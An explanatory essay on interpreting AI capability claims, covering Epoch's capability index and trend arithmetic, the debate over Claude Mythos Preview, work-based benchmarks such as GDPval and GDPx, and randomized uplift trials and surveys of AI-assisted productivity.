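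A benchmark's slope determines how much a gain in capability changes the score. WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A launch post that showed only ARC-AGI would therefore make this 10-point ECI gain look more than twice as large as a post that showed only WeirdML would.

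Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that reproduce the scores in the table. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so a model that saturates most tests may not get one until harder tests are available.

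Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters in the formula, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A one-point gain does not mean a model is 1% more capable, and a model at 160 is not twice as good as one at 80. One more ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to the score of a model that gets about 50% on ARC-AGI, and about 2 to the score of one that gets about 50% on WeirdML.

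Epoch AI cautions that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite excelling in its field. It computes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To limit the effect of developers' selective reporting, Epoch adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards. Before a model's release, when readers most need these additional results, both may be unavailable.

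### From points to months

A lead in points becomes easier to interpret when converted to time:

months ahead = 12 × (observed score − expected score) / yearly slope

The expected score is the starting model's score plus the trend's slope times the years between the two models' releases. For GPT-6 Astra, the natural starting model is GPT-5, which scored 150 and was released on 7 August 2025. Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's September 2026 page on the model, and OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. The gain is therefore 17 points in 392 days, or 12.9 months.

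Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a model released on 3 September should score 165.0. Astra scored 2.0 points more, which puts it 1.7 months ahead of trend (12 × 2.0 / 14). In an earlier analysis, with data going back to 2021, Epoch AI estimated a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the expected score is 166.1 and Astra's lead is 0.7 months. Astra was about one to two months ahead of trend, which is far less dramatic than its results on ARC-AGI-3.

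Choosing a different starting model can change the result more than choosing a different slope:

| Starting model | Release | ECI | Astra's lead at 14 points a year | Astra's lead at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 0.3 months | −1.1 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
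| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0.2 months | −0.1 months |

All five models held the record when they came out, so a writer could defend using any row. GPT-5 Pro gives the largest lead because it was itself about two points below the trend, which makes later models look further ahead. GPT-5 lay almost exactly on the trend, so it is a fair choice. A line fitted to all the record-setting models is a better baseline still. Epoch's line stood at 165.3 on 3 September, which puts Astra about a month and a half ahead. Epoch also gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. On that date it ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was well within it.

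A model's ECI can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch fits all the scores jointly and new data on other models can shift them. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, was 153.99 in an earlier edition and 153.06 by September. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 0.8 months of progress, about half of Astra's lead. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition. Even the comparison of Astra with Epoch's line falls slightly short of this, because Epoch drew the line from data of 1 September, before it had scored Astra. The uncertainty around each score is larger still. Claude Fable 5, which held the record before Astra, has an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to more than five months of progress, so these measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a lead of six weeks from no lead.

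The date of the measurement can also mislead. In the last week of August, the best model on Epoch's list was still Fable 5, from June, and the record was about two months behind the trend line. Someone writing then could have reported a slowdown, but a week later Astra had put the record ahead of the line.

Readers can also use the trend line to set a standard before a model has a score. For mid-November 2026, the line is at an ECI of 168.0, with a range from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat Astra on a coding benchmark by 69.9% to 65.5%. The trend alone would add nearly three points to the best ECI in the ten weeks after Astra, so some improvement over Astra is expected. A model released in mid-November would need an ECI above 174, about five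 months ahead of the line, to exceed Epoch's range.

### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

Epoch's September list has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, so the argument over its general capability has relied on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its earlier models and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. The line rises about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend.

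Anthropic also estimated that the slope had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the faster period. These ratios are weaker evidence than the five months, because a slope drawn through two neighbouring releases depends heavily on their announcement dates. If Opus 4.6 lay on the line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in the 61 days between the two announcements, a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24 points a year.

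The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the bend was specific to Anthropic's models. He converted Anthropic's values to Epoch's public scale, which put Mythos Preview at about 161, and compared it with models from all companies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam concluded that the field as a whole had not accelerated, because Claude models had consistently been well below OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead.

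Epoch's scores support most of this. Its trend line for all companies was at about 159.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a score of 161 would be 1.3 months ahead, a lead similar to Astra's. Claude Opus 4 was indeed 4 points below the best model when it came out in May 2025. But Naam's history is too simple, because Anthropic had closed much of the gap before Mythos Preview. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was level with OpenAI's best model, and only Google's Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead.

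Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful at all, and there are good reasons for doubt. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, few scores link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, and any conversion between the two scales depends on them. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also passes on a report that Anthropic had apparently set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made its values too high, and that Naam had not fully corrected for this.

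These problems affect the precision of Naam's figure more than his conclusion. With an error of 3 points in either direction, Mythos Preview would be anywhere from about one month behind the all-company trend to four months ahead of it, and its score would still fall within Epoch's range for that date. The anchoring mistake would also mean that the true score is below 161, which would strengthen his conclusion.

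Todd at first treated the two charts as evidence from two different indexes, perhaps with different mixes of skills. A commenter on his essay pointed out that both use the same Anthropic data. The conversion only stretches and shifts the scale, so it cannot straighten a bend in the Claude models' trend. The charts look different because one compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models and the other compares it with models from all developers.

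Mowshowitz considers Naam's comparison meaningful but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. He thinks Claude models have weaknesses that lower their ECI relative to their rivals, and that Mythos Preview presumably shares them. If it no longer lags behind those rivals despite these weaknesses, he thinks forecasters should expect more from Anthropic than they did before.

Epoch's later scores allow a test of both views on public data, though only for Mythos Preview's successors. A straight line fitted to the eight record-setting Claude models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 rises by 14.3 points a year. Fable 5, the public version of the next Mythos generation, is 4.4 points above that line, or nearly four months ahead. It is only half a point above Epoch's trend line for all companies. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, which Epoch never scored, then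 Naam was right about the field and Mowshowitz was right about Anthropic.

The same data help identify the cause of the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, so Todd thinks it was probably about five times larger. Mowshowitz also thinks the jump came mainly from Anthropic learning how to train a larger model usefully. If so, the smaller Opus models should have stayed near the old line, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are both within 0.2 points of it. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, so it is weak evidence about any help Mythos gave to Anthropic's researchers. Opus 5, released in July, is 1.7 points above the line, which could reflect some acceleration but could also be noise.

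Another possible explanation was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It gave external reviewers some further detail but did not publish it, so the public cannot check the claim. Todd reaches a similar view. He cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, far below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey. Todd estimates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic's researchers had reported a median gain of only twofold from Opus 4.6, the company's best model before Mythos Preview.

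Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the trend. The next three record holders, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5 and Astra, were 1.6, 0.5 and 1.7 points above Epoch's line. Epoch fitted the line partly to the first two, which pulls it towards them. Even so, the general index shows little sign of a new, steeper trend by September 2026.

### Why the trend alone cannot settle the claim

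If Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, then in April Anthropic had a model it would otherwise have had in September. Any effects on the economy or on one field could begin five months earlier, but the lead is not a measure of how large they will be. A model can be far ahead of trend and still not be good enough for work that matters, or be good enough and remain unused.

In March 2023, GPT-4 was about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI now draws through models from that period. The trend was slower then, so three points was a lead of about six months. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Yet world output still grows at around 3% a year, far below the thresholds for an economic transformation. GPT-4 may have had large effects that arrive slowly or stay within particular jobs, but nobody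 could have identified those jobs in 2023 from its position above the line.

Progress can also accelerate on fewer kinds of task than an index suggests. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration and found it in three, including the ECI. A single straight line best fit the fourth, an index built from WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers' recent training had not focused on such conditions. Epoch might also have missed a real acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. But if its explanation about training is right, progress has accelerated most on the tasks companies concentrated on in training, which may not include much ordinary work.

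The slope is more direct evidence for claims about AI research itself. If it doubled and stayed there over several model generations, that would be good evidence of the doubled progress described in Anthropic's threshold, but a single model above the trend line would not be enough. Even a sustained doubling would not show that automation was the cause.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a model because it is exactly on trend. The present trend is more than twice as steep as the 6 points a year Epoch finds for models without reasoning. At that older rate, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would have taken 34 months, and Astra would be 21 months ahead of trend instead of one or two. Readers who have grown used to the present rate may overlook how much changes in a year.

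Steady progress can also produce a sudden change in what a model is useful for. If a model is 10 points short of the difficulty of a task as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula gives it an 11% success rate. At 14 points of progress a year, the best model succeeds 70% of the time a year later, and 98% the year after that. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row, all five must succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing the job goes from almost zero to 17% and then to 89%. An employer who tried the best model each year would find it useless for the first two years, but in the third it might replace part of a department, even though capability had risen by the same amount each year.

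Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened with Mythos Preview. He does not regard the model as a break in trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but he believes it crossed a threshold in cybersecurity where the practical consequences changed. Whether another field has such a threshold, and how near it is, depends on the work in that field.

Todd applies the same reasoning to AI as a whole. He expects that current trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years even without an acceleration, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. He may be right about the pace, but his forecast also assumes that benchmark gains will keep turning into the ability to do real work. The ECI provides no test of that assumption because it contains only benchmark scores.

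## Tests built from real work and what they predict

Most benchmarks cover only a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of American jobs. Since 2025, several groups have therefore collected tasks from paid work, given them to models and compared the results with professionals' work.

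These tests are attractive mainly because a model can attempt a task such as writing a legal brief as soon as training ends, long before any economic data appear. Whether the result means anything depends on the test's construct validity and predictive validity. Construct validity is how well the test measures what it claims to measure, here the ability to do paid work. Predictive validity is how well its scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as how much a firm produces.

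### Three samples of paid work

The best-known of these tests is *GDPval*, which OpenAI published in September 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. Each task is a request for a finished product, such as a brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and usually comes with reference files.

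The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, which take a professional a median of five hours. An expert from the same occupation compares unlabeled work from the model and a professional, then picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, so later models may have been trained on them.

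The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* starts from individual transactions instead of occupations. To build it, Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240 of them. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the reported hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the finished work includes videos, 3D models and engineering drawings. Scale AI keeps 230 of the projects private, which reduces the risk of contamination.

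Automatic graders cannot yet judge such products, so people do. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects for which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, meaning that a "reasonable client" would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects.

Within about a month of each other, the top AI scores on two tests made from paid digital work were 47.6% and, on the Remote Labor Index, 2.5%. Different systems took the two tests, but the Remote Labor Index's longer projects and wider range of media probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure is the share of work that AI can do. Even the Remote Labor Index, the harder test, covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out projects that involve talking to the client.

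SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026 and hopes it will replace GDPval. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, reports that 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. The start-ups know the work well, but they benefit if a prominent test shows that models still need the kind of data they sell. The tasks come from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the first large AI revenues and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so the test does not represent GDP, despite its name.

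In GDPx, a model works in a simulated workplace with files and tools, using its developer's harness where possible. It has up to eight hours for each task. This is a limit on the model's running time, so it is not comparable with METR's time horizons.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Carbon cost about $16 per task, less than a third as much as either of the others. SemiAnalysis also found that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra comes first if the three fields in which the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are excluded.

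Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the best model's 12% is an average over eleven equally weighted fields, some graded pass-or-fail and others on a continuous scale. Several reports described it, not quite accurately, as the share of tasks the model completed. Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, so it averaged 14.7% in the other nine fields. A model that solved every law task and nothing else would score 9.1%, enough for fourth place. SemiAnalysis plans to update the results every three to six months, but with only one edition so far, there is no trend yet.

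### Context in the prompt

One of the finance tasks in GDPx tests whether a model can find the facts it needs, which GDPval leaves out. According to the business site Under30CEO, the model joins a private equity deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. It has to search about 2,000 files for the relevant facts, as a junior associate would.

If the same deal were a GDPval task, the prompt would contain all the necessary context. The median published GDPval task comes with a single reference file, and prompts often specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. To write such a prompt for the snack company, somebody would first have to go through the 2,000 files and decide which ones mattered. The model would then have only the calculations and the writing left to do, although that search is a large part of the associate's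 job.

On the GDPx finance tasks, every model except Gemini 4 Carbon scored zero. The search for relevant files may be the main reason, but the tasks could also be hard in other ways. To find out, SemiAnalysis would have to rerun the same deal with those files already selected.

OpenAI did a similar experiment in the other direction. Patwardhan and colleagues removed guidance from GDPval prompts until they averaged 42% of their original length, and experts then graded GPT-5's work. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI tested only one model this way, on an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop may not apply to newer models.

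### How far graders agree

Expert graders often disagree about which piece of work is better. On GDPval, two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie and the other does not. Two people flipping coins would score 50%, and two choosing at random between win, loss and tie would score 56%. The experts' agreement was therefore only about a third to two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

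Random disagreement between graders affects a model's overall score less than its result on any single task, because the score combines nine judgements on each of 220 tasks and individual errors largely cancel out. A preference that most graders share would still bias the score, and there is some evidence of one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for presentations. The article suggests that graders reward attractive layouts even when the content is no better.

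Plain-text tasks come from different occupations and may be harder, which could also explain the pattern. But OpenAI found that a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness carefully, along with some technical changes, raised its win rate by about five points. Employers care about presentation too, so this is partly a real improvement, but a higher GDPval score can reflect neater slides as well as better analysis.

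Automated grading is cheaper but adds another bias. OpenAI's grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, and less often when it grades OpenAI's strongest models. The grader runs on GPT-5, and language models tend to favour their own output.

### From a win rate to time saved

An employer wants to know how much time a model would save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for a simple arrangement in which a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if it is not good enough:

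expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its output took 109 minutes. A professional needed 404 minutes without help. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the expected time with the model is about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 61% of 404), compared with 404 without it.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
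| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who tries GPT-5 first, reviews its output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough works only 12% faster than one working alone. With GPT-4o, the professional would lose time. This approach saves time only if the model's success rate is greater than the time spent running the model and reviewing its output, divided by the time the professional would need to do the task alone. That threshold is about 28% here. If GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% is used as the success rate and the other values stay the same, the professional would work about 1.75 times as fast.

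By the same rule, a low automation rate is of little use. The average project on the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 28.9 hours. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first would save time only if somebody could check its work in less than 43 minutes.

The formula is pessimistic because people can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious mistake, which is too optimistic. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning that they would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used. One such error in a diagnosis could outweigh the savings from hundreds of other tasks.

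### Whether work tests measure something separate

If GDPval measures the ability to do paid work, its scores should contain information that a general index lacks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) checked this in two ways, using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, a test of work on a computer's command line, and two tests in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. Both of Zhu's main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

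The leaderboard gives GDPval results as Elo ratings, the kind of score used for chess players. These ratings come from comparing the models' work with each other's, so they rank the models but don't show how any of them compares with a professional.

Zhu's structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Scores on the twelve benchmarks are strongly correlated (0.79 on average). Newer models do better on almost everything, which could make unrelated abilities look like one, so Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date predicts. Economic benchmarks would count as separate if they formed their own factor and it explained more of the variation in scores than a factor from random data would. Only one factor, a general one, met that standard, so the economic benchmarks did not count as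 separate.

When Zhu made the analysis produce three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them. But a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers correlated with the same factor, and more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks did. So even this more favourable analysis gives little reason to call the factor economic.

The predictive test, by contrast, showed that a single index loses some of the information in the benchmarks. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

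Three factors improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, so the improvement does not set the economic benchmarks apart. The improvement appeared with both linear methods Zhu tried, which fitted the data best, but reversed with both methods based on decision trees. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would show whether academic tests alone can predict them.

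Three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, so a high GDPval score adds fairly little when a launch post already reports high scores on many other benchmarks. A surprising score is more useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, did clearly worse on GDPval than its other results predicted, which a buyer of office software would want to know. The 96 configurations also range from weak to very strong, which makes prediction easier. Among close competitors released in the same month, the variation that other benchmarks don't explain may determine which model is better at office work.

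### A cheaper substitute for GDPval

Wan and colleagues tried to predict GDPval scores for each occupation separately and at much lower cost. They matched requests from 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to the US Department of Labor's list of 2,087 work activities. Only 143 activities, or about 7%, had at least 50 suitable requests, so the public conversations covered few kinds of work well.

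The researchers therefore used artificial requests for the comparison with GDPval. One language model played a worker and wrote a request that would save time on a particular task, and another checked that the request was realistic and answerable. The tests cover 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with at least 50 requests for each. A third model graded the answers by comparing them with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. Wan and colleagues say the requests cost under $1,000 to produce and estimate that GDPval's cost at least $500,000, though they have low to medium confidence in the second figure.

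They ran ten models on the cheap tests and compared the rankings with GDPval's. The average rank correlation across occupations was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The tests also predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. This suggests the tests could provide a quick estimate for an occupation that GDPval does not cover.

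With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation has an approximate 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in every one. The study also left out some expensive frontier models to save money, and launch claims are usually about such models.

Artificial requests are an imperfect substitute for real ones too. Wan and colleagues had both kinds for 20 activities, and the two rankings again had an average correlation of 0.67. A rank correlation measures only order, so a test could put ten models in exactly the right order even if none were good enough for an employer to use.

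### From test scores to output, wages and profit

Zhu predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, as do Wan and colleagues. Neither study measures output, wages or profit, and even a perfect forecast of GDPval scores would not predict them. A firm's output also depends on whether its staff use the model, which tasks they give it and how long they spend checking the results. Wages depend on how many people can do the remaining work. If every competitor buys the same model and cuts its prices, customers may get most of the benefit and profits may hardly change.

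Wan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how large this gap could be. They had a language model play workers in hundreds of occupations and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save. By these estimates, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. But people used Claude little or not at all for 79% of the tasks with estimated savings of that size, according to Anthropic's records. The estimates may be too high, or people may not yet have found these uses. Apart from the limits of chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations were private data and companies' own software, and GDPval leaves out tasks that involve either.

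To close the gap, researchers would need to measure test scores and real outcomes for the same models and the same kinds of work. They could choose 40 occupations and five released models of very different ability, and score every model on tasks from every occupation. They would then randomly assign workers to one of the models or to no model for several months. The main outcome would be the amount of work that clients or employers accept per paid hour, including the hours people spend on checking and correction. The analysis would fit an equation such as:

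productivity gain = a + b × general index + c × score on the occupation's tasks

If c is close to zero, the work test adds almost nothing to the general index, and readers could ignore it when judging a new model. If c is clearly positive, c shows how much extra output to expect from a higher score on that occupation's tasks. The researchers should publish a forecast for a newer model before anyone in the trial uses it, to test whether the relationship holds for that model.

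With 50 workers for each combination of model and occupation, and another 50 per occupation without a model, the trial would need 12,000 people. Measuring wages and profit would require a longer trial that assigns whole firms instead of individual workers, because a firm sets pay and prices for everyone at once. Both trials would be expensive, but researchers could run them with models that are already public. The results would give readers a tested way to convert an unreleased model's scores into an expected gain, with a margin of error.

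## Trials with users and records of everyday use

Nobody has run a trial of that size, but researchers have run smaller ones, called uplift trials, that measure what people achieve with a model instead of what the model achieves alone. More recently, OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, succeed at jobs the companies' own staff give them. Both kinds of evidence can be available before a public release, and so far the results have been much less impressive than benchmark scores.

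### How an uplift trial works

In a randomized trial, researchers choose an outcome, such as the time someone needs to finish a task, and randomly assign people to work with or without the AI model. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who avoid it would be misleading, because the first group may be more skilled or have more suitable work. Random assignment evens out these differences on average, so the gap in outcomes between the groups estimates the model's effect, with a margin of error that researchers can calculate. Researchers can also randomly assign tasks instead of people, so that each participant does some tasks with AI and some without.

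An uplift trial includes the time people spend explaining a task, waiting for the model, and checking and repairing its work, most of which a benchmark leaves out. The trial can take place before public release, as soon as the developer considers the model safe enough for outsiders to use and gives participants a few days' access under a confidentiality agreement.

### METR's two trials with developers

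*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports the best-known uplift trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

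This result is out of date as evidence about current models. The tools dated from early 2025, and the developers were experts who already knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The 40-point gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is still relevant, because many later claims about AI and productivity come from people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

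| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, though both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

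Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it shows no saving at all.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the benefit of AI had grown since early 2025.

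The bias gets worse as models improve, because a more useful model makes people less willing to work without it. A trial of this design is therefore most likely to understate the effect of a model that transforms programming.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers have also tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work, a central question in assessing the risk of biological weapons. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with ordinary internet resources alone. They registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data. The main outcome was completing a whole series of laboratory procedures related to making viruses, which 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it did.

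The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and nine successes are too few to rule out that AI helped. By a standard calculation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. A model that doubled a novice's chances could easily have produced these results. The trial would have needed about 630 participants to detect a doubling four times out of five.

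Measuring an outcome that more participants reach would have been easier than running a larger trial. Hong and colleagues also compared success on the five individual tasks, and the group with AI did better on four of them. Their pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence against a modest benefit and provides no direct evidence about models from 2026.

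### A trial that finishes before the release

These novices worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's second trial took just as long to produce results. Developers take much less time to announce or release a model after its first users get access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after opening it to staff. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon to a few cybersecurity companies on 30 September 2026 and released it to everyone on 13 October, the same day it published the launch post, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

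A trial could fit into such a period if the researchers prepared everything except the model in advance. One possible design uses a standing panel of 60 professionals and a set of half-day tasks that other people have already tried out. Each participant does six tasks over three days: two without AI, two with the best public model and two with the unreleased one, in random order. Graders who don't know which tool the participant used decide whether the work is acceptable, and the researchers measure the total time taken to produce acceptable work, including corrections. If everyone takes part in the same week and grading takes another week, the results are ready within two weeks.

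That gives 120 tasks in each condition. If working times vary about as much as they did in METR's first trial, this is enough to detect a 20% difference between two conditions about four times out of five. Because the researchers assign the tasks, participants can't withhold any, and people are more likely to accept one day without AI than months without it. METR lists shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks among its options for future trials.

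Comparing the new model with the best public one is the most useful comparison for judging a launch claim, since buyers already have the public model. It would work even if every participant refused to work without AI. Three days is too short to show how people learn to use a new tool or whether it helps with a project that takes months. The developer would also have to agree in advance to publish the result, or only the favourable trials would appear.

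### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and can cover work that is hard to study in one. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI helped them. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them or their team). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

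The difference arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. She completed that task 20 times faster. But if she would have given up only two hours of other work for the dashboard, it was worth only twice the time she spent on it. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's staff polls also counted such tasks as the full number of hours they would have taken by hand, which would have inflated their answers.

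Even answers about value may be too high. Respondents have to imagine how the month would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may do different work, but METR leans towards the explanation that they were better at correcting for the tendency to overestimate.

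METR also checked the claims of seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and judged both claims exaggerated. In another case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the quantity of work had risen more than its value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

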